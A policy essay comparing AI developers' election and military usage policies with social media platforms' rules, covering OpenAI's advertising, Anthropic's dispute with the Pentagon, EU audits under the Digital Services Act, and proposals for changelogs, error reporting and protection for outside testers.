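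The broad definition leaves OpenAI with the same hard cases that Facebook and Twitter had with issue ads. It also excludes some useful messages. OpenAI takes no ads from government bodies, so an election office can't pay to tell ChatGPT users where to vote. Meta made an exception for such ads when it stopped carrying political ads in the European Union.

Short policies also leave a lot to the company's interpretation. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, call chatbots' content policies "paper-thin" and point out that Meta's use policy for its AI is just over three pages long, compared with about 80 pages of rules for its social networks. Carozza and Nossel are both members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they may favor the detailed rules that the Board works with. But they are right that a ban on "disinformation" with no further detail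 will raise the same questions for a chatbot as it did for Facebook.

Neither social media companies nor AI developers face much of a penalty for failing to enforce a voluntary election rule. AI developers may be more exposed to private lawsuits, because according to Carozza and Nossel, legal experts largely agree that Section 230 won't protect chatbots the way it protects platforms. If a chatbot falsely accuses a candidate of a crime, the candidate might be able to sue the developer. That gives developers a reason to prevent false claims about real people, but little reason to enforce a ban on campaigning, since an honest fundraising text doesn't harm anyone who could sue.

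Enforcement also costs AI developers money. Anthropic estimated how much revenue came from customers who had broken its rules, and the estimate suggests that removing all of them would have been expensive.

### Advertising at OpenAI

When Appel wrote her paper, most social media companies relied on advertising, while the leading AI companies relied more on subscriptions. That difference has since narrowed. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling". It also cites internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

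OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose to $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a shopping peak that may have inflated the latter figure. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

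OpenAI has already loosened some of its advertising rules. In January it promised to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics." In April it stopped automatically excluding conversations about medical, legal and financial advice from advertising, though it still excludes those that reveal a serious health condition or emotional distress. In August it began accepting ads for legal services in the United States. OpenAI recorded these changes in a public changelog.

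OpenAI's changelog lists no change to its ban on political ads, but the company describes such ads only as "currently disallowed." For now, OpenAI has little financial reason to accept them. Political ads brought in a small share of Meta's revenue, and X began accepting them again after many of its other advertisers had left, whereas OpenAI is gaining advertisers.

Advertising could even make OpenAI more willing to enforce its ban on campaigning, because the company doesn't place ads in conversations that involve political persuasion or campaigning. If someone with a free account asks for 500 attack messages, OpenAI would pay for the computing and lose no ad revenue by refusing. A social media platform, by contrast, can show ads to everyone who comes to read a politician's inflammatory posts.

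This placement rule also means OpenAI must have some way of recognizing political persuasion in conversations. The company could use it to estimate how much campaigning happens on ChatGPT, but its statement on the midterms gave no such estimate.

NYU's center also worries that a company might adjust a chatbot's answers to please advertisers without users being able to tell. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes the replies. This should reduce the risk, but outsiders can't check that the two are separate. If OpenAI ever accepts political ads, voters will have to trust that a candidate's spending doesn't affect what ChatGPT tells them about that candidate.

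### Where AI developers differ from platforms

Five differences could make AI developers' rules more or less reliable, open to outside checks and durable than the platforms' rules were.

| Difference | Reliability | Transparency | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers control creation, not distribution | Mixed | Lower | Lower |
| The model itself can refuse | Higher | Lower | Slightly higher |
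| Developers can identify paying customers | Higher | Little effect | Lower if large customers object |
| People can download some models | Lower | Higher | Mixed |
| Classifiers have improved | Higher | Little effect | Higher |

A developer can stop a false leaflet from being written, while a platform usually acts on a post after people have started to see it. But once the user has the leaflet, the developer can't take it back or find out how many voters receive it.

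Outsiders also see less of what the developer does. Appel notes that people can usually tell when a platform removes a post, while a chatbot may avoid part of a request without explaining why. A developer can therefore drop a rule with less public notice. Anyone could look for the videos about the 2020 election that YouTube stopped removing, but when a chatbot starts answering requests it used to refuse, only the people who make those requests find out.

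Training a model to refuse gives all its users roughly the same rule. Under Facebook's cross-check program, a regional team or senior executive could reconsider a decision for a senator, but nobody reconsiders each of a model's answers this way. The company can still give a favored customer a different model or weaker safeguards. Trained refusals can also outlast layoffs, until the company replaces the model. Other safeguards can change much faster. Stability AI, for example, suddenly began blocking political images before the 2024 election.

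An AI developer has contracts with its business customers and holds their payment details, so it can identify a company such as Delphi, which built the Dean Phillips chatbot, and cut off its access. The developer knows much less about people with free accounts. Losing its biggest customers would also cost it the most money, so those customers have more influence over the rules.

Developers have the least control over models that people can download, and can't add new refusals to a copy that someone already has. This weakens the case for strict rules on other models, because a company that turns campaigns away may just lose their business to a downloaded model that does the same work. But downloaded models are the easiest kind for researchers to study. They can test one as often as they like, and the developer can't close their accounts or change the model partway through.

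Better classifiers should make fewer mistakes like Facebook flagging a Ford dealer's ad as political. They may also reduce the need for thousands of human reviewers, which would remove one reason to withdraw a rule. But they can't settle what counts as political, because even specialists using Facebook's own definition didn't always agree.

These differences suggest that AI developers will enforce clear rules better than platforms did, but that outsiders will find enforcement harder to check. The differences give less reason to expect the rules to last.

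### OpenAI's ban on military use

Usage policies cover more than elections. Developers' rules on military use also test the analogy, because money and political pressure have both given companies reasons to change them.

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as uses with a high risk of physical harm. The rewritten policy still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. The Intercept revealed the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had gone mostly unnoticed until then and could open the lucrative defense market to OpenAI.

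OpenAI's changelog describes the new version only as "clearer" and more specific to each service. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

OpenAI's removal of the ban looks a lot like the platforms' rollbacks. The company published the new text without pointing out what it had removed, much as Meta had when it rolled back its rule on ads about stolen elections. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, so it was unclear how much practical force the ban had even before it was removed. Five days after removing it, the company announced its rules for the 2024 elections.

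OpenAI could have made a good argument for a narrower rule when it changed the policy. Read literally, the old ban would have stopped a military office from using ChatGPT for paperwork, which some US personnel already seemed to be doing.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. WileyConnect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop its usage restrictions for the department, except those on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. A $200 million contract was at stake, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

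Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a day early in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards.

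Hegseth carried out the first threat. On March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the label covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. Even so, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

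The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. Hegseth had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had illegally punished the company for its views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

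Anthropic might not regain the Pentagon as a customer even if it wins in court. According to MeriTalk, the San Francisco ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and by June the department was already about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

This case is strong evidence that AI developers will not always give way. Meta's staff worried about what Republicans might do to the company, whereas Anthropic knew of specific threats and kept its two restrictions anyway. But Anthropic had already given up its other restrictions for this customer, and the two it kept concerned life, death and civil liberties. A company might not risk billions of dollars to keep a rule on campaign texts. In November 2026 Anthropic dropped its ban on personalized campaign targeting, although no comparable threat was publicly known.

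The dispute also shows that penalties can be uneven. The government punished Anthropic for keeping a rule, while OpenAI faced no similar penalty for removing its military ban two years earlier.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of OpenAI's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract otherwise allows use for "all lawful purposes."

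The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's summary. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Where none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't prohibit the use. OpenAI's campaigning ban has a similar gap between a broad public rule and a narrower working definition.

OpenAI also relies on practical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on weapons or other devices, operates its own classifiers, and involves staff with security clearances. On March 2 it announced added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The practical safeguards may work better than a written rule alone, but the public can't inspect a classified system. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the protections were probably weaker than OpenAI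 claimed, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof.

### Special terms for governments

Anthropic's public usage policy allows it to tailor restrictions for certain government customers, and the tailored terms can differ greatly from the public ones. The current public policy bans uses of Claude such as developing weapons and managing a battlefield, while the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon contained only two restrictions.

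Contracts that give some Anthropic customers different rules resemble Facebook's cross-check program in that powerful users get more favorable treatment and the public can't see the details. But Anthropic discloses that some customers may have different rules, while Facebook said the same rules applied to everyone even as it gave listed users extra reviews. A contract also sets the terms in advance. Cross-check let staff reconsider a violation after learning who had committed it.

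The clause could also matter for elections, because a governor's office is a government customer, though a campaign is not, and the governor may be running for reelection. Anthropic requires tailored terms to fit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities," which should rule out campaign work. But the clause doesn't exempt the election rules from tailoring, so the company could in principle relax them for a government's messages about a contested policy. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

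### A small sample of companies

Most of the evidence about platforms comes from Meta, Google and Twitter between 2016 and 2025. Three companies are a small sample, and these three didn't act independently. They watched one another, answered to the same Congress and responded to the same elections. When two of them dropped their rules on the 2020 election, they may have been responding to the same political situation, which would make their decisions closer to one case than two.

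Donald Trump's claims about that election were also unusual. If the president had accepted defeat, the platforms might have had fewer rules to withdraw and faced less pressure to withdraw them. Governments outside the United States may also pressure companies differently. Constantin argues that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could not have happened in the same way in Europe.

The evidence is also skewed toward companies that let people study them, which may make Facebook look worse than less open competitors. The AI record has a similar bias because journalists have tested ChatGPT more than many smaller chatbots.

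Google and Meta develop AI as well as running platforms, so their past behavior may be a fairly direct guide to their future behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and businesses from Google and Meta, and even those two responded very differently to the same pressure from the Pentagon.

### Five predictions

The analogy is more useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The deadline for most of these is the next US presidential election, on November 7, 2028.

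| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| By Election Day 2028, OpenAI will let campaigns create at least one kind of mass message that it now prohibits, such as fundraising texts. | On that day OpenAI still bans campaigns from creating emails, texts, robocalls and social media posts. |
| OpenAI and Anthropic will both still prohibit false information about when, where and how to vote. | Either company removes the ban or exempts politicians from it before Election Day. |
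| ChatGPT and Claude will each refuse at least 95% of plain requests for messages with a false voting date or place. | In 2028 an outside test of at least 300 such requests finds a lower rate for either chatbot. |
| Neither company will voluntarily publish both its suspensions under election rules for 2028 and the number it reversed on appeal. | Either company publishes both figures by June 30, 2029, without a legal requirement. |
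| By the end of 2028, outsiders will discover that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI loosened a political rule, or stopped enforcing it, without announcing the change. | Researchers compare the policies and repeat the same tests every month through 2028, and find no such change. |

The prediction about campaign messages is based on the record of both social media companies and AI developers, which have found it harder to keep rules that restrict ordinary politics than rules against false voting instructions. But OpenAI has kept its general ban since 2023, so the prediction could easily be wrong.

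The 95% figure is evidence against the analogy. TikTok approved most of the false election ads in one 2022 test, but AI developers can train their models to refuse requests for false election content, and Claude has done very well in Anthropic's own tests. If ChatGPT or Claude often fails an independent test that uses straightforward requests, this training matters less than it seems to.

The prediction about unannounced changes is the hardest to refute, because doing so requires someone to run the monthly tests. If nobody runs them, the absence of known unannounced changes will be weak evidence of how the companies behaved.

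The platforms' record does not clearly predict whether OpenAI will start accepting political ads. X reversed its ban within four years, while TikTok has kept its ban since 2019. OpenAI's choice may depend on how badly it needs the money when the next campaign begins.

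## Which arrangements would make AI usage policies easier to rely on?

In July 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, published *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024). The report's 22 recommendations include what developers should prohibit, how chatbots should inform voters, and several ways for outsiders to check whether a company keeps its promises. The table compares some of Harper's proposals with what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in December 2026.

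| Proposal | OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep election policies in one place and date every change | Partly adopted. OpenAI has a changelog and Anthropic keeps old versions online, but OpenAI explains its campaigning ban on a help page with no history. |
| Report violations and error rates, at least quarterly in major election years | Not adopted. Both have published occasional figures. |
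| Give researchers access to usage data | Mostly not adopted. Anthropic releases summaries. |
| Accept appeals | OpenAI accepts appeals against account penalties. |
| Increase penalties for repeat violators | Both take earlier violations into account. |
| Enforce election rules all year | Both policies apply all year, but outsiders can't check how steadily the companies enforce them. |
| Ban campaigning and demographic targeting, at least for now | OpenAI bans scaled campaign messages. Anthropic allows honest campaigning and targeting. |

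The companies may have taken these steps for their own reasons. Anthropic had published its election tests a month before Harper wrote, and he cited them as an example for the industry to follow. Neither company has really adopted regular reporting of error rates or access to usage data, the proposals that would reveal the most about enforcement.

### Change logs

A changelog takes a company little effort to keep, but its value depends on what the company records. Readers would have noticed sooner that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use if its changelog had shown the old and new wording side by side.

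In March 2021, Twitter decided to stop enforcing its rule on the 2020 election but left the text unchanged, so a record of the wording alone would have missed the decision. A log of policy changes therefore needs to cover enforcement too. OpenAI has logged such a change before, when it recorded that it had stopped approving applications in advance.

Definitions also affect how easily users can rely on a policy. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to have an outside audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of these audits. It found that some companies explained changes to their terms unclearly, and some relied on links to live pages for their moderation policies. A company can rewrite a linked page without changing the terms themselves, as OpenAI can with its definition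 of campaigning. Harper's solution was to put clarifications on the formal policy page, or at least link to them from there.

### Error rates with counts

Harper asked developers to publish the number of requests that break their election rules, the error rates of their classifiers and refusals, and the makeup of the teams responsible. Readers need the counts as well as the rates, because even a low error rate can affect many people.

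A company could measure precision fairly easily by having people recheck a random sample of flagged conversations, as the New York University team did with Facebook ads. Recall is much harder to measure because, at the violation rate Anthropic reported (about 0.002% of conversations), a company would need to examine five million random conversations to find 100 violations. People can't read that many, and software might miss the same violations as the original classifier.

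A practical alternative is to plant test requests. A company could let an outside group send 1,000 prohibited requests through ordinary accounts, then publish how many the model answered and how many of those the company's other systems caught. The result would apply only to the kinds of requests tested, but it would cover more of the enforcement process than a score for the model alone.

A legal duty to report figures doesn't guarantee that they will be good. The DSA requires the largest services to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each EU language. KPMG counted three services that failed the audit of the relevant provision and seven that passed with criticism. Some had not published these figures at all.

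### From voluntary code to legal benchmark

Europe has tested what happens when voluntary promises gain legal force. Technology companies agreed on the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says it reviewed this first version and published guidance in May 2021 on fixing the shortcomings. In June 2022, 34 signatories presented a stronger code with 44 commitments and 128 measures, including labels and searchable libraries for political ads. Each company still chose which commitments to accept.

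Agence Europe notes that X left in 2023. The companies that stayed often failed to show that they were keeping their promises. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that it found a "clear gap" between their commitments and the verifiable evidence.

In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators approved integrating the code into the DSA, effective July 1. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), auditors now check the signatories' commitments every year, and regulators use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has reduced the risks it creates.

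The platforms had already reduced their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures each service had accepted in 2022 with those it accepted in January 2025. The average number of measures per service fell by 31%, from about 77 to 53. The number of accepted measures on political advertising fell by 55%, and the number on fact-checking fell by 64%.

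| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 |

Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that had signed the code, linked the cuts to the coming legal duties. The timing also fits Donald Trump's return to office, so the law may not have been the only cause. Counting measures also gives minor and major promises equal weight. But some of the companies' reasons were weak. LinkedIn said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated the risk of election misinformation as high in its own assessment.

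Companies can still leave the code. An EU official said of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay," according to Digital Journal. But a large platform that rejects a commitment has to show that it addresses the risk at least as well another way, so leaving is harder to justify than it was in 2023.

If lawmakers made AI usage policies binding, developers would have a reason to promise less. For example, a developer could delete its ban on campaigning to avoid liability for failing to enforce it. Lawmakers could prevent this for the most important rules by requiring every large developer to meet a minimum standard, such as taking reasonable measures against false voting instructions. The other rules could remain voluntary.

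### What the European audits found

KPMG reports that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations in DSA audits fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second. But 19 of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion, because a service can meet most of its obligations and still fail the audit. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it has an interest in how people see the audit system.

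Article 14(4), which is especially relevant to usage policies, requires services to enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Seventeen services passed this part of the audit outright, six passed with comments, and none failed. But the auditors relied mostly on the processes and controls they had examined for other parts of the law, which isn't the same as checking whether a sample of decisions was correct.

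Outside tests give a less favorable picture. The Spanish fact-checking group Maldita.es reported election disinformation to five platforms before the 2024 European Parliament elections. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), the platforms took no visible action on 45% of the posts. Facebook acted on 88% and YouTube on 24%. Some of the posts may not have broken the platform's rules, so these figures are not error rates, but they show differences between platforms that a set of passing grades does not.

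Platforms also choose their auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X used this freedom. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected risks to society. X declined to make the changes FTI recommended on these duties, then hired BDO instead. BDO followed an industry guideline under which auditors should, in many cases, withhold an opinion on matters the Commission is already investigating.

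Oddly, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second year, while Wikipedia received the highest share of negative opinions of any service. The guideline's rationale is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Either way, the public loses an independent opinion on the companies that worry regulators most.

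An audit of an AI developer would be more useful if the auditor, besides reviewing paperwork, sent the product prohibited requests and rechecked a sample of the developer's decisions about accounts. A regulator could also choose the auditor, or at least require the developer to explain why it replaced one.

The Commission can impose fines without waiting for an auditor. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because X's ad library lacked essential data and was hard to access. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Enforcement has also become a diplomatic dispute, because the US government has announced it will join the legal challenge to the fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

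### Access and protection for outside testers

The DSA gives researchers a right to study the largest platforms, but they have struggled to use it. The law requires platforms to give access to public data, such as posts that anyone can see, "without undue delay." Democracy Reporting International cites an early study that found an average wait of a month and a half. The organization itself applied to X in April 2024, had no conclusive answer by November, and sued. A Berlin court denied its request but confirmed that researchers can enforce this right in national courts, including outside the country where a platform has its headquarters.

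Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. By May 20, 2026, they had filed almost 50 requests but obtained no data, a Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The official thought the process was improving. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, shared lessons from their own rejected request to help other applicants. The DSA auditors issued no negative opinions on researcher access in the second year, partly because the process for internal data had not yet begun.

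Researchers can still measure a lot from public posts. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) estimated that misinformation and disinformation made up about 25% of the TikTok posts it sampled, weighted by exposure, compared with about 8% on Instagram. No platform gave Science Feedback non-public data. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers who study AI developers need either users to donate conversations or permission to run tests.

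Harper suggested that developers let users donate their conversations, and mentioned the Ad Observer browser extension as a model. Facebook shut down the accounts of the researchers behind that extension, which shows that researchers have little security when a company can withdraw permission at any time. Legal protection would bar a developer from suing or suspending researchers who follow published conditions. The conditions could require researchers to register their accounts, limit their requests and keep harmful output private. Without such protection, a researcher who asks ChatGPT for a false polling notice looks the same to the developer as someone who plans to send it.

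If testers register with a company, the company could give them stricter safeguards than everyone else gets. To prevent this, a regulator or university could hold the list of testers' accounts instead, and confirm a tester's identity only if the company tries to suspend their account.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing conversations than to testing, because researchers who run tests write their own requests and expose nobody. Donated conversations can contain details about the user's family, colleagues or patients, who never agreed to take part. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, says researcher access must include safeguards for personal data and for businesses' legitimate interests. For AI, researchers could work with donated conversations in a secure system and publish only totals. But the safeguards for businesses shouldn't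 let a company withhold an embarrassing error rate as a business secret.

### Appeals and enforcement between elections

Appeals help people whom a company has wrongly punished, and the share of appeals that succeed gives outsiders some indication of how often the company makes this mistake. But many people never appeal, and the share doesn't measure violations that the company missed.

KPMG found that 24% of the audited services failed to properly tell users the outcome of a complaint and their further options, up from 15% a year earlier. Under the DSA, users can also take a dispute to an independent body, which has 90 days to decide. That would be too slow for a campaign that loses its ChatGPT account two weeks before an election. AI developers could promise to decide complaints within two days during the last month of a campaign and publish how often they meet that deadline.

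Appeals also suit account suspensions better than refusals. If a chatbot refuses a question about a historical political movement, the user will probably rephrase it or try another chatbot. Harper wanted users to be able to appeal refusals too, because appeals would help developers find classifier mistakes, but a button for reporting wrong refusals might help just as much.

Harper also recommended enforcing election rules all the time, partly because a company needs an accurate list of candidates and officials to enforce many of them, and it can't build one overnight. Stability AI's example supports his recommendation, since the company blocked almost no political images until two weeks before the 2024 election, when people had already had months to make fakes. Countries also vote on different dates, so a company that prepares only for American elections will leave other voters with less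 protection.

Some measures can reasonably be temporary. Protect Democracy's *Tech Platforms’ Consequential Choices in the “Year of Elections”* (2024) recommended that social media platforms limit how often an account can use features such as invitations, and tighten those limits around voting. It cited an internal Facebook finding that 0.3% of users sent 30% of the invitations that helped the original "Stop the Steal" group reach 360,000 members in a day.

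A similar limit could make OpenAI's campaigning rule clearer. If the company limited the number of campaign messages an account could create each week, users would know what "scaled" meant. The limit would apply equally to every party, although it wouldn't cover messages that a campaign copies and sends with other software.

### The end of political ads on Meta and Google in the EU

Stricter rules can also lead companies to abandon an activity. The EU's regulation on political advertising took effect on October 10, 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*, it requires platforms to label political ads and disclose who paid for them, how much, and how they were targeted. Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU four days earlier, according to its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google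 had announced that it would also stop before the regulation took effect.

Meta called the requirements "unworkable." Google's *An update on political advertising in the European Union* argued more specifically that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, and that no dependable data existed for identifying ads about every local election in 27 countries. The objection to the definition is plausible, since specialists couldn't agree on how to classify many of Facebook's issue ads. It's harder to accept from Meta, which had used a similarly broad definition for years, although the regulation also restricted targeting more than Meta's own rules had.

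Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* presents the regulation as a response to a decade of inconsistent voluntary disclosure. That fairly explains why Europe acted, but the regulation left parties and charities without two of their main ways to advertise online. They can still publish ordinary posts, but these favor those who already have a large following.

Like Twitter in 2019, Google and Meta still have to recognize political ads to reject them. Google, Microsoft and TikTok all dropped the disinformation code's measures on political ads, saying they didn't carry such ads or would soon stop. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban is also a policy, and asked for regular figures on how many political ads each company removed and how quickly. It had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections.

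The same loophole could appear in AI. If a law required reports only from developers that allow campaigning, a developer could avoid reporting by banning campaigning and enforcing the ban loosely. Campaigns that followed the ban would lose a useful tool, while others kept using it. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring the same reports from developers that ban an activity as from those that allow it.

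### What the law requires of AI developers

As Klyman noted, the EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models disclose their usage policies to regulators and business customers, but doesn't make them enforce those policies. This provision gives voters and journalists no right to learn how often a developer acts on violations.

Other parts of the Act impose stricter duties on high-risk systems, including risk assessments and human oversight. Democracy Reporting International reads this category as covering systems designed to influence elections or how people vote. Calabrese and Müller (2025), in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*, found the coverage unclear and recommended that the EU include such systems explicitly. Providers also largely decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. A chatbot developer could cite its ban on campaigning as proof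 that it didn't design its product to influence elections, which could help it avoid the stricter duties even if it barely enforces the ban.

The DSA goes further, but only for some products. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. That update added no other chatbot. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the law has no category for large AI services, so the Commission used the closest one.

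ChatGPT now falls under an EU law that requires services to enforce their terms diligently and undergo audits. It is unclear how fully the law covers OpenAI's political rules, because a law on search engines applies less naturally to a request for 500 fundraising texts than to an answer about polling places. Services that the European Commission designated in 2024 had their first audits in 2025, so the public may not see ChatGPT's first audit until late 2027.

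The First Amendment gives American lawmakers less room to copy these rules. Calabrese and Müller point out that several state laws on moderation have failed on constitutional grounds. They cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about California's attempt to make platforms report how they moderate content. A law that required OpenAI to publish its error rate on "election disinformation" might face the same challenge, because the company would first have to say publicly what it counts as disinformation. Courts might be more likely to accept a duty to report neutral facts, such as the number of suspended accounts.

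### Free speech and evasion

A legal duty to enforce a usage policy could also restrict users' speech. OpenAI is free to refuse to write campaign messages, and a volunteer who wants them can turn to another company. If a government could fine OpenAI for helping that volunteer, the company's private restriction would become close to a state limit on political speech. Officials could also use vague rules against disinformation to pressure a company whose chatbot criticizes them. Duties to explain the rules, apply them evenly and report the results carry less of this risk because they leave the company free to decide what to allow.

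Publishing some details of enforcement would help people evade the rules. If OpenAI announced that it investigated accounts after 200 campaign texts, a dishonest campaign could open five accounts and write 199 on each. Companies often object to openness for this reason, as Facebook did when a reporter asked for its reviewers' instructions, but it doesn't justify withholding yearly totals, old versions of a policy or the share of suspensions that a company reversed.

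A developer could show the sensitive details to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusions. People would then have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't examine, and they would have little reason to do so if the developer could replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.
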